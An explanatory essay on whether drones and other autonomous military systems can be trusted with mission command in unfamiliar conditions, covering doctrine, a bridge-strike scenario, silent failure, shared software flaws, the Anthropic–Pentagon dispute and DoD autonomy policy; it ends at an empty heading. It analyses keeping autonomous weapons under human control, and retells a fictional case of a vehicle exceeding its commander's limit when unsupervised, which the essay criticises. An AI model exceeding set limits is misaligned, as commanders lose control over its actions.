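# Can machines be trusted with mission command when conditions differ from their training?

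## What mission command asks of a subordinate

In mission command, the superior states the purpose and limits of an operation and the subordinate chooses the method. A company commander might receive an order to keep the enemy off a hill until dark, along with the reason for it, and decide for herself where to put the machine guns. If the enemy turns up somewhere else, she can use that reason to work out what to do next.

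Armed forces now have drones and ground vehicles that can carry out parts of a mission with no human at the controls, and some officers and researchers want to use mission command with these machines too. Critics object that the machines do well in the conditions their makers prepared them for but do badly elsewhere without giving any sign of it, whereas a human subordinate would see that the plan had stopped making sense. Whether the critics are right depends on how both people and machines perform in unfamiliar conditions. It also depends on what mission command requires of a subordinate, and military doctrine (the official guidance on how a force fights) is fairly specific about that.

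### The principles

Mission command, or *Auftragstaktik* in German (roughly "mission tactics"), grew out of the reforms that followed Napoleon's defeat of the Prussian army at Jena in 1806. The German army wrote it into its drill regulations in 1888.

The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) defines mission command as an approach that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution appropriate to the situation". The approach is based on the premise that no plan covers every possibility, no one person can make every decision in a battle, and the people on the spot often know best what is going on. Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025), commanders give subordinates the "what" without necessarily the "how".

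The U.S. Army lists seven principles of mission command: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. The Australian Defence Force's *ADF-P-0 Command* (2024) lists the same seven in almost the same words. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine* (2022) instead has two fundamentals, trust and mutual understanding, and under them lists unity of effort, timely and effective decision-making, and decentralized execution.

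Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state. It guides subordinates when their orders no longer fit the situation, and they may improvise only within it. The U.S. Army wants it no longer than a brief paragraph, and plain enough that soldiers two levels down can remember it without the written order. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes Australian doctrine, which also includes the method in the intent and so, on paper, leaves the subordinate a little less room. NATO adds that the intent should respect the law and include a clear statement on protecting civilians.

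Mission orders carry the intent down the chain. They set out who, what, when, where and above all why, and they leave out how. Ulysses Grant's letter to William Sherman of April 1864, which the U.S. Army reprints as a model, is about as pure a case as exists. Grant wanted Sherman to break up Johnston's army, get as far into enemy country as he could and damage its war resources, and he left Sherman free to do it in his own way. (He did ask to see the plan.)

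Disciplined initiative is a subordinate's departure from the plan, within set limits, to serve the commander's intent. Under U.S. Army doctrine, subordinates follow the plan "until they realize their orders and the plan are no longer suitable". This may happen because the enemy does something unforeseen, a worse threat appears, or a better opportunity arises than the plan offered. Subordinates then have a duty to act. They weigh whether the gain outweighs the risk of disrupting the coordination of the wider operation, and whether the action furthers the higher commander's intent. If there is time, they contact their commander first. If they cannot get through, they must depart from their orders on their own authority and report when they can. If they are unsure whether to call or seize a fleeting opportunity, they should act, as long as the action stays within the intent.

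One of the Army's illustrations of mission command is the airborne assault on Sicily in July 1943. Some 3,400 paratroopers were supposed to form a buffer ahead of the seaborne landing, but winds of up to 40 knots blew them far from their drop zones. Small groups tore down communications lines, set up roadblocks and attacked whatever enemy positions they came across, and German reports put their numbers as much as ten times too high. None of this was planned, but it served the purpose of the drop.

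The remaining principles are what make it reasonable to grant anyone such freedom. Commanders delegate more to people whose competence they have seen, and subordinates use their initiative more readily when they expect their commander to back them afterwards. NATO is blunt about shared understanding: acting on intent when communications are limited works only if people at all levels think very much alike, and a commander cannot assume that of strangers. Risk acceptance means taking risks on a reasonable estimate of the outcome; the U.S. Army calls it gambling when a commander stakes the force without one. And however much authority commanders hand down, they remain responsible for what their subordinates do with it. (How many of these principles a machine could meet is in dispute.)

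Armies do not always behave this way. General Townsend of the US Army, in remarks published by Joint Base Langley-Eustis, admitted that many soldiers find the idea "confusing or insincere" because practice falls so far short of it. US Army doctrine also ties the degree of control to factors such as risk, the unit's training and the legal and ethical ambiguity of the task, and it expects tighter control over an opposed river crossing than over a pursuit. The Australian Defence Force has moved from a single concept of mission command towards command on a spectrum. Hill and Niemi (2017), in *The Trouble with Mission Command*, go further and reject mission command as a default. They argue that whoever best understands the situation should decide, and that this person may be a staff officer far from the fighting. A commander can likewise give a machine a degree of freedom between full remote control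 and the latitude of a general, for example by giving a drone a purpose but setting very narrow limits on what it may do.

### When the link goes down

A remotely piloted drone sends pictures to its pilot and receives steering commands over a radio link. An enemy can jam the link by flooding the frequency with noise, or destroy the relay that carries it, and a hill can also block the signal. The drone can then circle, turn for home, crash, or carry on with whatever instructions it has aboard. It can complete the mission only if it carries on, and software must then make the choices the pilot would have made.

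The main attraction of delegating to machines is that they can keep acting when communications fail. Hepworth and colleagues argue that a permanent, high-bandwidth control link is open to interference and degradation, and that a force becomes more resilient if it hands authority for local decisions to the machine. Hill and Niemi trace mission command to a time when commanders had no means of sending explicit orders throughout a battle, and although they criticize it, they accept it for units cut off from higher oversight. A drone whose link is jammed is in roughly the same position. The U.S. Air Force's *Mission Command* likewise justifies the approach for its human commanders on the grounds that the service expects to fight in contested and degraded environments.

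Speed is another reason. Hill and Niemi expect networks of fast autonomous systems to act too quickly for a local human commander to intervene usefully. They conclude that automation will push meaningful human control up to higher headquarters. But if jamming cuts off those headquarters, they can control the systems only through the order they gave before launch.

Proposals for giving machines mission orders differ widely in how much they demand of the machine. The US Army Transformation and Training Command's *Mission Command*, a list of officers' papers with summaries, includes a 2020 paper in which Lieutenant Colonel Eric Steele suggests giving drone swarms mission-type orders as pre-programmed mission profiles or AI-enhanced algorithms, so that they don't need constant communication. A pre-programmed profile is arguably not a true mission order, since it works only in conditions its writers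 foresaw. Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, imagine something closer to one, in which a soldier states the objective, the wider purpose, and any limitations and preferences, and the swarm works out the execution. They add that the soldier and the algorithm must share a common set of reference points. This is a demanding condition, because it amounts to the shared understanding that armies spend years of training trying to build between people.

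### The bridge order

Suppose a commander sends armed drones to destroy a road bridge to stop an enemy armoured column from crossing from the far side. On the way, jamming cuts their link to the commander. When the drones arrive, the situation is not the one the commander expected. The column may have already crossed, refugees may fill the bridge, or friendly troops may now need it.

A good lieutenant in the drones' place would need three abilities. She would have to perceive that something had changed, recognize that the change defeats the order's purpose or breaks the limits that came with it, and choose a response that her orders and the law permit. Hill and Niemi make a related distinction between situational awareness, which is knowing what is happening, and situational understanding, which is knowing why it is happening and what to do about it. They think awareness is becoming easier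 to get as sensors improve, while understanding remains as rare as ever. Their "understanding" covers both judging the purpose and choosing the response, and the bridge example gives some reason to treat those as separate abilities.

If the column has already crossed, the bridge will still look exactly as the planners expected. A camera that searches only for the bridge would miss the signs of the crossing, such as churned-up ground on the near bank, vehicles under the trees, or an empty road where there should be tanks. Even if the drones detect the column, whether to drop the bridge remains an open question. Dropping it can no longer keep the column out, but it might cut off the column's fuel supply, which the higher commander could well want, or it might cut off the defenders' only route for a counter-attack. American doctrine ties each commander's intent to the intent two levels up, and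 a subordinate needs that wider intent to make this choice. Holding fire and returning to report is probably within the limits, but hunting down the column, which the order never authorised as a target, probably is not.

Refugees on the bridge are easier for the drones to recognize, at least in daylight. The strike still has a military purpose, because the tanks are still coming, but it is ruled out by the law of war and by the statement on civilians that NATO wants in the intent. The harder problem is choosing what to do instead. The drones could wait for the bridge to clear, but their batteries are limited and the column is getting closer. They could crater the approach road, if the order allows another aim point, or abandon the mission and return.

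Friendly troops at the bridge are the hardest case. A camera may detect soldiers and vehicles, and even identify their side correctly, but it can't show whether they need the bridge. They might be guarding it, or they might be waiting to withdraw across it under a plan that changed after the drones took off. NATO, writing about military units in general, lists friendly fire among the risks of acting autonomously without a full picture of the situation. The best response might be to let the troops cross and then destroy the bridge behind them, which requires knowing when the last of them has crossed.

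If the drone destroys the bridge when it should not, the outcome alone does not show why. The software may have failed to detect the refugees. It may have detected them, but nothing in it connected people on the bridge with the decision to strike. Or it may have made the connection but had no acceptable fallback (what a system does when it can no longer carry out its task safely, such as holding fire or returning). Better cameras would help only with the first fault. Likewise, a test in which a drone reliably recognises refugees is not yet evidence that it would spare them.

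There is a gap for human subordinates too. Under American doctrine, they must depart from the plan once they "realize" that it no longer fits, but none of the seven principles of mission command is about realizing this. Armies rely on competence and shared understanding to make it happen, and doctrine cannot establish how reliably they do.

### Two kinds of autonomy and how they fail

Engineers have two broad ways of getting a machine to act on its own. In rule-based autonomy, the machine follows rules the engineers wrote, such as "if the drone is within 500 metres of the stored coordinates and the camera image matches the stored picture of the bridge, release the bomb." In learned autonomy, the machine's behaviour comes from training, either on data or by trial and error. For example, a recogniser learns from thousands of labelled photographs to identify tanks. A single drone can use both,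 with a learned recogniser feeding a hand-written rule about when to fire.

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in the training data and those the system meets in use, such as when all the training photographs date from summer and the column arrives in snow. Brittleness is a sharp loss of performance when conditions leave the range a system was built or trained for, as when a recogniser that finds nearly every bare tank finds almost none once the crews have hung branches over them. (Hepworth and colleagues use "brittleness" for dependence on radio links, a separate weakness.) Rule-based systems can also be brittle. The drone with the stored picture, for example, may circle a half-collapsed bridge without finding a match.

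Silent failure is an error that the system neither signals nor reacts to. Trained recognisers sometimes report high confidence when they are wrong, so one could label a bus full of refugees as an armoured carrier and the attack would go ahead. Brittleness alone would be a nuisance, since a drone that got lost in the snow but flagged the problem and flew home would only have wasted a sortie. Critics argue that machines are both brittle and prone to fail silently, and when a machine is out of contact, no operator is watching who might catch the mistake.

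Distribution shift also differs from a plan that no longer fits, although discussions of "unfamiliar conditions" tend to confuse the two. If the column has already crossed, the order is obsolete, even though every picture the drones take may look just like the training data. In heavy snow, the recogniser may make more errors while the order remains sound. An alarm for unfamiliar images would help with the snow, but it would not detect the obsolete order, because an ordinary bridge and an empty road look familiar.

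## The case against delegating to machines

Lieutenants make mistakes too, so the objection to giving machines mission orders has to be about more than the fact that machines err. In its strongest form the argument has five premises:

1. War regularly produces conditions that nobody trained or programmed the machine for.
2. In those conditions, the machine performs much worse.
3. The machine does not register the drop, so it carries on as before.
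4. A human subordinate in the same position would usually notice that something was wrong.
5. A machine that has lost contact has no supervisor to catch the error.

If all five are true, a commander who gives a purpose to a machine that is out of contact, and lets it choose its own method, should expect grave mistakes that a person would have avoided and that no one will be able to stop.

The argument needs every premise. A machine that detected the drop could fly home, and if people were as slow to notice it as machines, the argument would count equally against delegating to people.

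"Performs" must also cover more than accuracy. A drone that destroys a bridge after the column it was meant to stop has crossed has not achieved what the commander wanted, even though an engineer who counted only hits would record a success.

### Why critics expect machines to fail

*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article on military automation, revives an argument that computer scientist David Parnas made in the 1980s against the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's planned automated missile shield. Parnas pointed out that nobody can write fire-control software without assuming certain characteristics of the enemy's weapons and targets. The enemy can change some of those characteristics on the day of battle, and the likely result is "subtle but fatal errors". Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before the war it was meant for, either.

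Parnas had hand-written software in mind. The article extends the worry to trained systems, which depend on plentiful data and many chances to practise, while wars are rare and confusing. Success in commerce may therefore be a poor guide to success in combat. This is fair, but human officers can't practise the next war either, so the lack of practice counts against machines in particular only if they cope with surprise worse than people do.

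Paul Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, writes in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that autonomous systems do "precisely what they are programmed to do". This makes them reliable when their programming suits the situation and frustrating when it doesn't. Unlike humans, they "lack the ability to step outside their instructions" and use common sense. Scharre expects that machines may well outperform people in normal conditions, and he assumes for the sake of argument that an autonomous weapon can do its basic task lawfully most of the time.

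Scharre supports the premise about silence with a 2015 experiment on image classifiers. The classifiers identified animals and other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence, in pictures that looked to people like static or wavy lines. Those networks are now outdated, but the experiment showed that a classifier can be highly confident and badly wrong.

Scharre thinks a more sophisticated machine would only partly solve the problem. It can handle more situations, but its operator will find it harder to predict where it will fail. Scharre calls it a misunderstanding to say that complex systems are simply unpredictable, since they may behave predictably and safely under most conditions. But nobody can check all the conditions, so a commander may not know which missions not to give the machine.

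Cummings (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare*, offers a way to guess where that boundary lies. She extends a scheme by Rasmussen and ranks tasks by how much uncertainty they involve. Skill-based tasks, such as holding an aircraft steady by watching the dials, involve the least. Machines do these well because good sensors give them constant feedback. Rule-based tasks rank next. For example, when a fire light comes on, the pilot stabilises the aircraft and looks up the procedure, and a machine can often do the same.

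People rely on knowledge when no rule quite fits. Cummings's example is the US Airways flight that lost both engines to a bird strike after taking off from New York in 2009. Captain Chesley Sullenberger had to work out quickly whether he could reach an airport, and he chose to land on the Hudson River instead. No autopilot of the time could have responded that way. Expertise, the highest level, is the fast judgement experienced people make under pressure, for instance when deciding whether to release a weapon.

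The bridge order involves the whole range, from skill to expertise. Flying to the bridge is a skill, and turning for home when the link drops can be a rule. (The Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone, could already land itself after losing contact.) Working out that the column has crossed takes knowledge. Deciding what to do about refugees on the span, with the tanks still coming, takes expertise. A drone following a rule would have to detect when the rule no longer applied, and Cummings sees no guarantee that a learning system can detect an event it has never encountered, or even one that differs slightly from those it has.

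Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, reaches a similar view by drawing on two military theorists. John Boyd, an American fighter pilot, described combat decisions as a repeating loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Johnson thinks the important step is orientation, though many readers take the loop to mean that the faster side wins. Orientation is where people make sense of what they observe in light of their culture, experience and circumstances, and it also affects what they look for. Johnson takes from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, the point that an enemy reacts, so nobody can predict the outcome of an action from past cases. Commanders need what Clausewitz called "genius" to find their way through the confusion, and Johnson thinks mission command depends on it.

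He also argues, as do Hunter and Bowen (2023), that command needs abductive inference, which means working back from odd evidence to whatever would best explain it. Machine learning is inductive, so it extracts a pattern from many examples and applies it to the next case. People can also reason abductively. For example, a lieutenant who finds an empty road and churned-up ground on the near bank could conclude that the column has already crossed, even if nobody had ever described such a case to her.

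Johnson's argument is weakest where it infers what a system can do from how it learned. A system that learned by induction might still find the right explanation for an empty road, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does. The article also covers only "narrow" AI, built for particular tasks, and it appeared in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. It therefore settles little about the general-purpose models that came afterwards, which are large models trained on broad data and usable for many tasks.

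### No one there to stop it

Faulty military software has often been fixed by people at the scene. Parnas recalled programmers travelling by helicopter to Navy ships to repair it, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. He thought software became reliable only through such repairs, and that a missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for them. Programmers would also be unable to fix a drone's software while it was behind enemy lines with a jammed radio.

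Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* describes how the American Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, killing the pilots. The operators had physical access to the system, so they could at least disable it before it did the same again. A software kill switch might let operators disable a machine from a distance, but only while the link works and the machine still responds to commands.

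Scharre describes the danger of lost contact more precisely with the term "damage potential," meaning how much harm a failing system can do before a human can correct it. He compares weapons that hunt enemy radars by asking what would happen if the same targeting software in each began to mistake friendly or civilian objects for targets.

The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes, and its crew has to fire it at a known or likely radar. Only objects within its seeker's view during that time are in danger, and the crew can decline to fire another. The Harpy, an Israeli munition, can circle for more than two and a half hours and search a wide area, so it has far more time to find a wrong target, although it can hit only one. A reusable drone with several missiles and no communications link to its operators, which was hypothetical when Scharre wrote, could keep attacking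 wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition.

The software fault is the same in all three cases, but how long and how far the weapon can act on it differs. A commander can limit both before launch, for example by sending the drones to one named bridge for twenty minutes. Each limit, though, takes away some of the subordinate's room to adapt, which is what makes mission command attractive.

### Never, or not yet?

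Critics of delegation make three claims that each need different evidence. They argue that machines cannot, even in principle, exercise mission command when conditions differ from their training, that machines do it worse than people today, and that machines' errors are worse because every copy of a system shares them.

Fewer critics than the rhetoric suggests claim that machines could never, even in principle, adapt to novel situations. Scharre grants, in a footnote to his line about stepping outside instructions, that a future general AI could in theory consider the wider context and adapt, though he expects it would bring worse problems. Cummings wrote nearly ten years ago that knowledge-based reasoning and true expertise were beyond computers "for now", and that letting a drone decide whether a target met the criteria for weapons release was "still several years away".

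Johnson comes closest to arguing that machines can never be trusted with mission command. He treats ethical and moral leadership as intrinsically human, and he regards machine learning's weaknesses in new situations as structural, so engineers cannot simply patch them. Yet even he accepts that a general AI could, conceptually, run Boyd's whole loop without a human, a prospect he finds alarming. The critics' main works therefore support withholding mission command from the machines that existed when they wrote, but give little support to ruling it out permanently. Their conclusion has to be checked again as the technology changes.

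The claim about today compares machines with human subordinates, so it depends on how often conditions are new as well as on how badly machines handle them. In an invented example, a human makes a serious mistake on 5% of missions in familiar conditions and 20% in new ones, while a machine does so on 1% and 60%. If one mission in twenty takes place in new conditions, the machine makes a serious mistake on about 4% of all missions and the human on nearly 6%. If one in five does, the machine's rate is about 13% and the human's is 8%. The two rates are equal when about one mission in eleven takes place in new conditions.

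With these figures, the machine may still be the safer choice overall, even though it performs much worse in unfamiliar conditions and the human usually copes. A critic can reply that some mistakes matter more than others. Defense One gives the hypothetical example of self-driving cars that cut road deaths by 90%, but where a human driver could easily have prevented the deaths that remain. People might find those deaths very hard to accept despite the lower total. Similarly, a commander whose drones bombed a bridge full of refugees would be unlikely to persuade many people by citing the drones' average performance.

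### The dispute over Anthropic's models

Anthropic, which makes and sells the Claude models, made the most prominent recent statement of the claim about today's machines. The company had long supplied the U.S. Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In January 2026, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the department asked for "unrestricted use" of the company's technology for all lawful purposes. Anthropic held to two exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human in the loop.

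Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, explained the second exception on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that frontier AI systems today are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and that, without proper oversight, nobody could rely on such weapons to exercise the critical judgement that professional troops show every day. He left open their future use. He thought they "may prove critical for our national defense" and had offered to work with the department on making the systems more reliable, but it had not accepted. In remarks broadcast by WBUR (2026), he said that nobody had solved a "basic unpredictability" in AI models, which is a stronger claim than Scharre's.

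Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell had already restated the government's position before a Friday deadline for the company to accept its demands. AP reported him as saying that the department had no interest in using AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", but would not let the company dictate limits. His statement does not settle whether the models are reliable. The department had no need to argue that they could run such weapons, since it said it did not want them, and the dispute was over whether a supplier may restrict what its customer does.

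The dispute that followed was over the same issue. On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing business with it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

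A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, in a separate case under a different law. The majority held that the supply chain risk label depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will. The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse, Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Neither ruling depended on whether a frontier model is reliable enough to control a weapon.

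Amodei's statement deserves some weight as evidence, because companies rarely tell a customer that their product isn't good enough, and the Pentagon contract at stake was worth up to $200 million, according to Mondaq. But the statement contains no test results. It also concerns frontier models, so a commander can learn little from it about a small drone with purpose-built software and one target.

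### A hundred copies of the same mistake

The claim about shared errors would hold even if machines were better than people on average. If each of 100 drones has a 1% chance of a serious failure on a given mission, the expected number of failures is one per mission, whatever causes them.

If the drones fail independently, for example from a cracked lens on one and a bad motor on another, the chance that none fails is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Five or more fail on roughly one mission in 300. The chance that all 100 fail is 0.01^100, which is effectively zero.

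Suppose instead that all the risk comes from a software flaw shared by every drone and triggered by fresh snow. All 100 drones then fail together on one mission in 100, and none fail on the rest. The average is still one failure per mission. Even if only a tenth of the risk were shared, all 100 drones would fail together on about one mission in a thousand.

Shared failure can be less dangerous than independent failure. If a single stray bomb is enough to bring down the bridge with refugees on it, independent failures give a 63% chance of disaster and a shared flaw gives 1%. But shared failure is much worse when harm grows faster than the number of failures. A commander whose drones misfire one at a time can ground the rest after the first few. If 100 of them attack friendly troops along a whole front on the same morning, the commander may have no chance to react, and the attack could lose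 a battle or widen a war. Scharre calls this mass fratricide, and he argues that a fleet of autonomous weapons could be catastrophic even if each one failed less often than a weapon under human control.

He gives an example of a shared flaw, although it does not involve autonomous weapons. When eight F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, the same flaw shut down their onboard computers as they crossed the international date line, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. Everyone knew where the date line was, but testing had not revealed how the software would react to crossing it.

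Scharre contrasts this with the variety among people. One person's mistake can kill many, but thousands of people across a battlefield are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way. This is probably right, though armies try to reduce that variety. NATO, for example, wants subordinates who think very much alike, and soldiers who share a doctrine and a faulty briefing can make the same mistake. Still, if a company of a hundred people is wrongly told that the far bank is clear, any one of them might spot something odd and shout. A hundred copies of one program, looking at the same snow, are much more likely to all miss it.

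## The case for delegating to machines within limits

A commander who thinks a drone is much less perceptive than a good lieutenant may still have reasons to delegate to it. She might keep its task so narrow that few surprises can arise, or doubt that lieutenants notice as much as the critics assume. If the enemy is jamming the radio, the other weapons she could send might perceive even less. She might also count on the staff who plan and review the strike to catch what the drone misses. These are replies to different parts of the critics' objection, and some are much stronger than others.

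### Which principles a machine can meet

Bunker (2020), in *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control*, asked which of the U.S. Army's seven principles of mission command suit an armed robot. He started out sceptical, writing that mission command was meant only for people and that machines feel neither fear nor comradeship and do not understand honour or self-sacrifice.

Viher (2020), who reviewed the paper, gives Bunker's reasons for each principle. Competence and risk acceptance suit machines because both can come from calculation, but trust does not, because people build it over time through shared experience. A machine can understand a mission logically but not morally. It can follow intent and orders and exercise disciplined initiative only in part, when the problem is mathematically well defined. Bunker expected machine decisions to fall well behind human ones as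 problems get more complex, which they do on a modern battlefield.

Hepworth and colleagues revisited his verdicts six years later and were more generous:

| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Yes | Not reassessed |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Disciplined initiative | In part | Yes, within functional bounds |
| Shared understanding | In part | Yes, as functional confidence |
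| Mission orders | In part | Yes |
| Commander's intent | In part | Yes |

They attribute the change partly to recent advances in AI, but they also require less of the machine. It no longer has to understand the mission as a person does, and needs only a working model of the objectives, the constraints and the commander's intent. They left out competence because they kept only the principles that armies list most often. That omission is unfortunate, because critics say machines lack competence in unfamiliar conditions.

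Their evidence is a story, which they describe as fictional, about an uncrewed ground vehicle that has to carry an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses a partly covered route, prioritises concealment over speed, and tells the vehicle to send a message with a recommendation if any deviation would add more than 5% to the travel time. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle reports this, detects that the message was not delivered, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the decision afterwards.

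A good lieutenant would probably have done the same. But the vehicle exceeded its limit when nobody could stop it, and Hepworth and colleagues count this as a success because it served the intent. In an armed drone, the same freedom would let the software decide when it may exceed a limit on the use of force. A fallen tree is also an easy surprise to handle, since the vehicle can measure the delay in minutes. The story would have been a harder test if the enemy had overrun the hospital.

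### Settling the conditions beforehand

The commander has to set any limits that must hold when the link is down before launch. In a 2023 chapter also called *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes doing this with an "advance control directive". She named it after the advance care directives in which people state what medical treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Commanders would authorise a system's actions ahead of time for situations they can't supervise, because the system might act too fast, there might be too many machines to watch, or a vessel might spend so long doing almost nothing that no one could stay alert.

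Devitt argues that careful ethical reasoning can't be hurried, so people should do it while they have time and can consult experts. They would first get to know the system in simulations, exercises and trials, slowing it down or speeding it up until a human could judge its decisions. The directive then works like a contract. After an incident, investigators can compare what the machine did with what its commanders authorised.

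Devitt's main concern is responsibility. She leaves it to others to write the prohibitions and operational limits for each deployment, and she considers it an open question whether machines behave predictably enough. The International Committee of the Red Cross, whose position she describes, wants humans to be able to intervene in time and deactivate the weapon, an ability that no document written before launch can provide.

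A directive for the bridge order might confine the drones to one bridge for twenty minutes, forbid every other target, and tell them to hold fire if they see people on foot on the bridge. Such a list of exceptions covers only what someone thought of. If the commander forgot to include the case where the column has already crossed, the drones will destroy the bridge even though doing so no longer serves a purpose.

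She could instead require evidence that the reason for the strike still holds, by letting the drones attack only if they see armoured vehicles approaching on the far side. If the road is empty, they do not strike, even if nobody foresaw why it might be empty. This seems to be the best version of the case for bounded delegation. It counters the premise that war keeps producing conditions nobody prepared the machine for, since the drones now often hold fire by default when they meet such a condition. The enemy can exploit this by hiding the tanks under trees until the drones' time runs out.

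Limits also differ in what a drone must measure or recognise to obey them. To stay near the bridge for no more than twenty minutes, it needs a clock and its own position, though an enemy can make the position uncertain by jamming satellite navigation. To obey a rule about tanks or refugees, it has to recognise them. If it mistakes a bus full of refugees for an armoured carrier, it can satisfy every condition in the directive and still kill the passengers. Engineers can add runtime assurance, a monitor that hands over to a simpler controller before the drone breaks a safety limit, but the monitor can act only on what it can measure.

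The medical comparison is weakest here because nobody at the bridge has the doctor's role. A doctor at the bedside can notice when a patient's directive doesn't fit the situation and ask the family.

### What American policy requires

The United States has made some of these limits official policy for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026) and updated it in January 2023. Under the 2023 text, developers must test such weapons in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy using realistic countermeasures. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time, area and other constraints its commander and operators intend. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator before continuing. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports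 that commanders and operators must also take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

Asking an operator is a sensible fallback while the link works. Devitt gives the example of the Ocius Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance vessel that crosses the ocean on its own but switches to remote operation when it has to avoid a collision. But links can fail. The Federation of American Scientists noted at the time that the 2012 version of the directive listed degraded communications among the causes of unintended engagements, alongside human error, coding errors and enemy cyber attacks.

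A jammed drone that can't keep to its limits has to break off, but first it must detect that it can't keep to them. This is fairly easy for limits on time and place, but it is much harder to detect that a strike no longer serves the commander's intention of stopping the column.

The directive also says that if communications fail, semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms must not select and attack targets that an operator has not already chosen. The drones could still bomb the bridge, because the commander chose it, but they couldn't seek out and attack the column. However, the rule doesn't prevent an attack on a chosen target that the machine should now spare. It also doesn't cover fully autonomous weapons, though these generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding.

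These requirements may already have changed. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the department to update the directive. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) gives the deadline as 90 days, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* places it in early September. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked Hegseth in a letter how the department would reduce the risks if a revision sped up fielding or compressed testing (Gallego, 2026). It is unclear whether the department met the deadline.

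The Pentagon is in a hurry to field autonomous weapons. A memo of 30 November sets a deadline of 1 October 2027 for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to reach initial operational capability (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### The idealised lieutenant

The critics' premise that a human would usually notice something wrong depends on which human they have in mind. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that critics compare machines with a soldier who perceives accurately, reasons calmly and acts as he means to. He points out that bias, fear, anger and exhaustion distort real soldiers' perception and judgement.

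The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued along similar lines since the 2000s. He says that people under stress tend to fit new information to what they already believe. He also says that a robot has no need to protect itself, so it doesn't have to shoot first when it is unsure.

Suppose the lieutenant at the bridge has slept only three hours and headquarters has told her that tanks are coming. When headlights appear at the far end, she may well take them for tanks. A drone could fly low over the bridge for a closer look, and at worst the enemy would shoot it down.

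But the critics only need a human officer to do better than the machine in unfamiliar conditions, and a tired officer may still do better than a drone that wasn't trained on snow. Arkin's advantage also depends on the drone detecting its own uncertainty. If it classifies the buses as armoured carriers with high confidence, nothing will prompt it to take a closer look. Heller writes mostly about whether machines could comply with the law of war, and a machine might comply while destroying a bridge that no longer matters.

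In Viher's account, Bunker expected human ingenuity and adaptability to win out over machines in war. He granted that computers had beaten humans at chess, Go and poker, but put this down to the clearly defined setting of a game. Settling the matter takes evidence on how often people actually notice that a plan has stopped making sense, not just the lists of strengths and weaknesses that Bunker and Heller offer.

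### What else the commander could send

The comparison with a lieutenant also assumes that a lieutenant is available. In the story by Hepworth and colleagues, the commander's alternatives to a machine are all bad. The commander turns to the ground vehicle only after enemy air defences have ruled out an evacuation by air, and a traditional evacuation would take more soldiers out of the fight.

At the bridge, the alternatives to using the drone might be to fire a missile at the bridge's coordinates or to let the column cross. The missile would hit the bridge whoever was on it. A drone that recognises refugees only some of the time would still spare more of them than the missile would.

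On this reply, the critics' five premises may all be true, but they are not enough to rule out delegation, because a human who would have avoided the mistake is no help if she can't reach the bridge.

The case for delegating is weaker in battles where the commander has other ways to stop the column. She may have a crewed aircraft, engineers who could have placed charges on the bridge the day before, or a drone that she can steer through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming doesn't affect. In some battles, it would also be better to let the column cross than to risk hitting a bridge full of refugees.

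A more discriminating weapon may also be used more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that refugees are on the bridge in one mission out of ten and the drone fails to recognise them 40% of the time. Ten missile strikes would then hit refugees once on average, and ten drone missions 0.4 times. If the commander sends drones on thirty missions because they seem safer, they would hit refugees 1.2 times on average, more than the ten missiles would.

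### The people around the weapon

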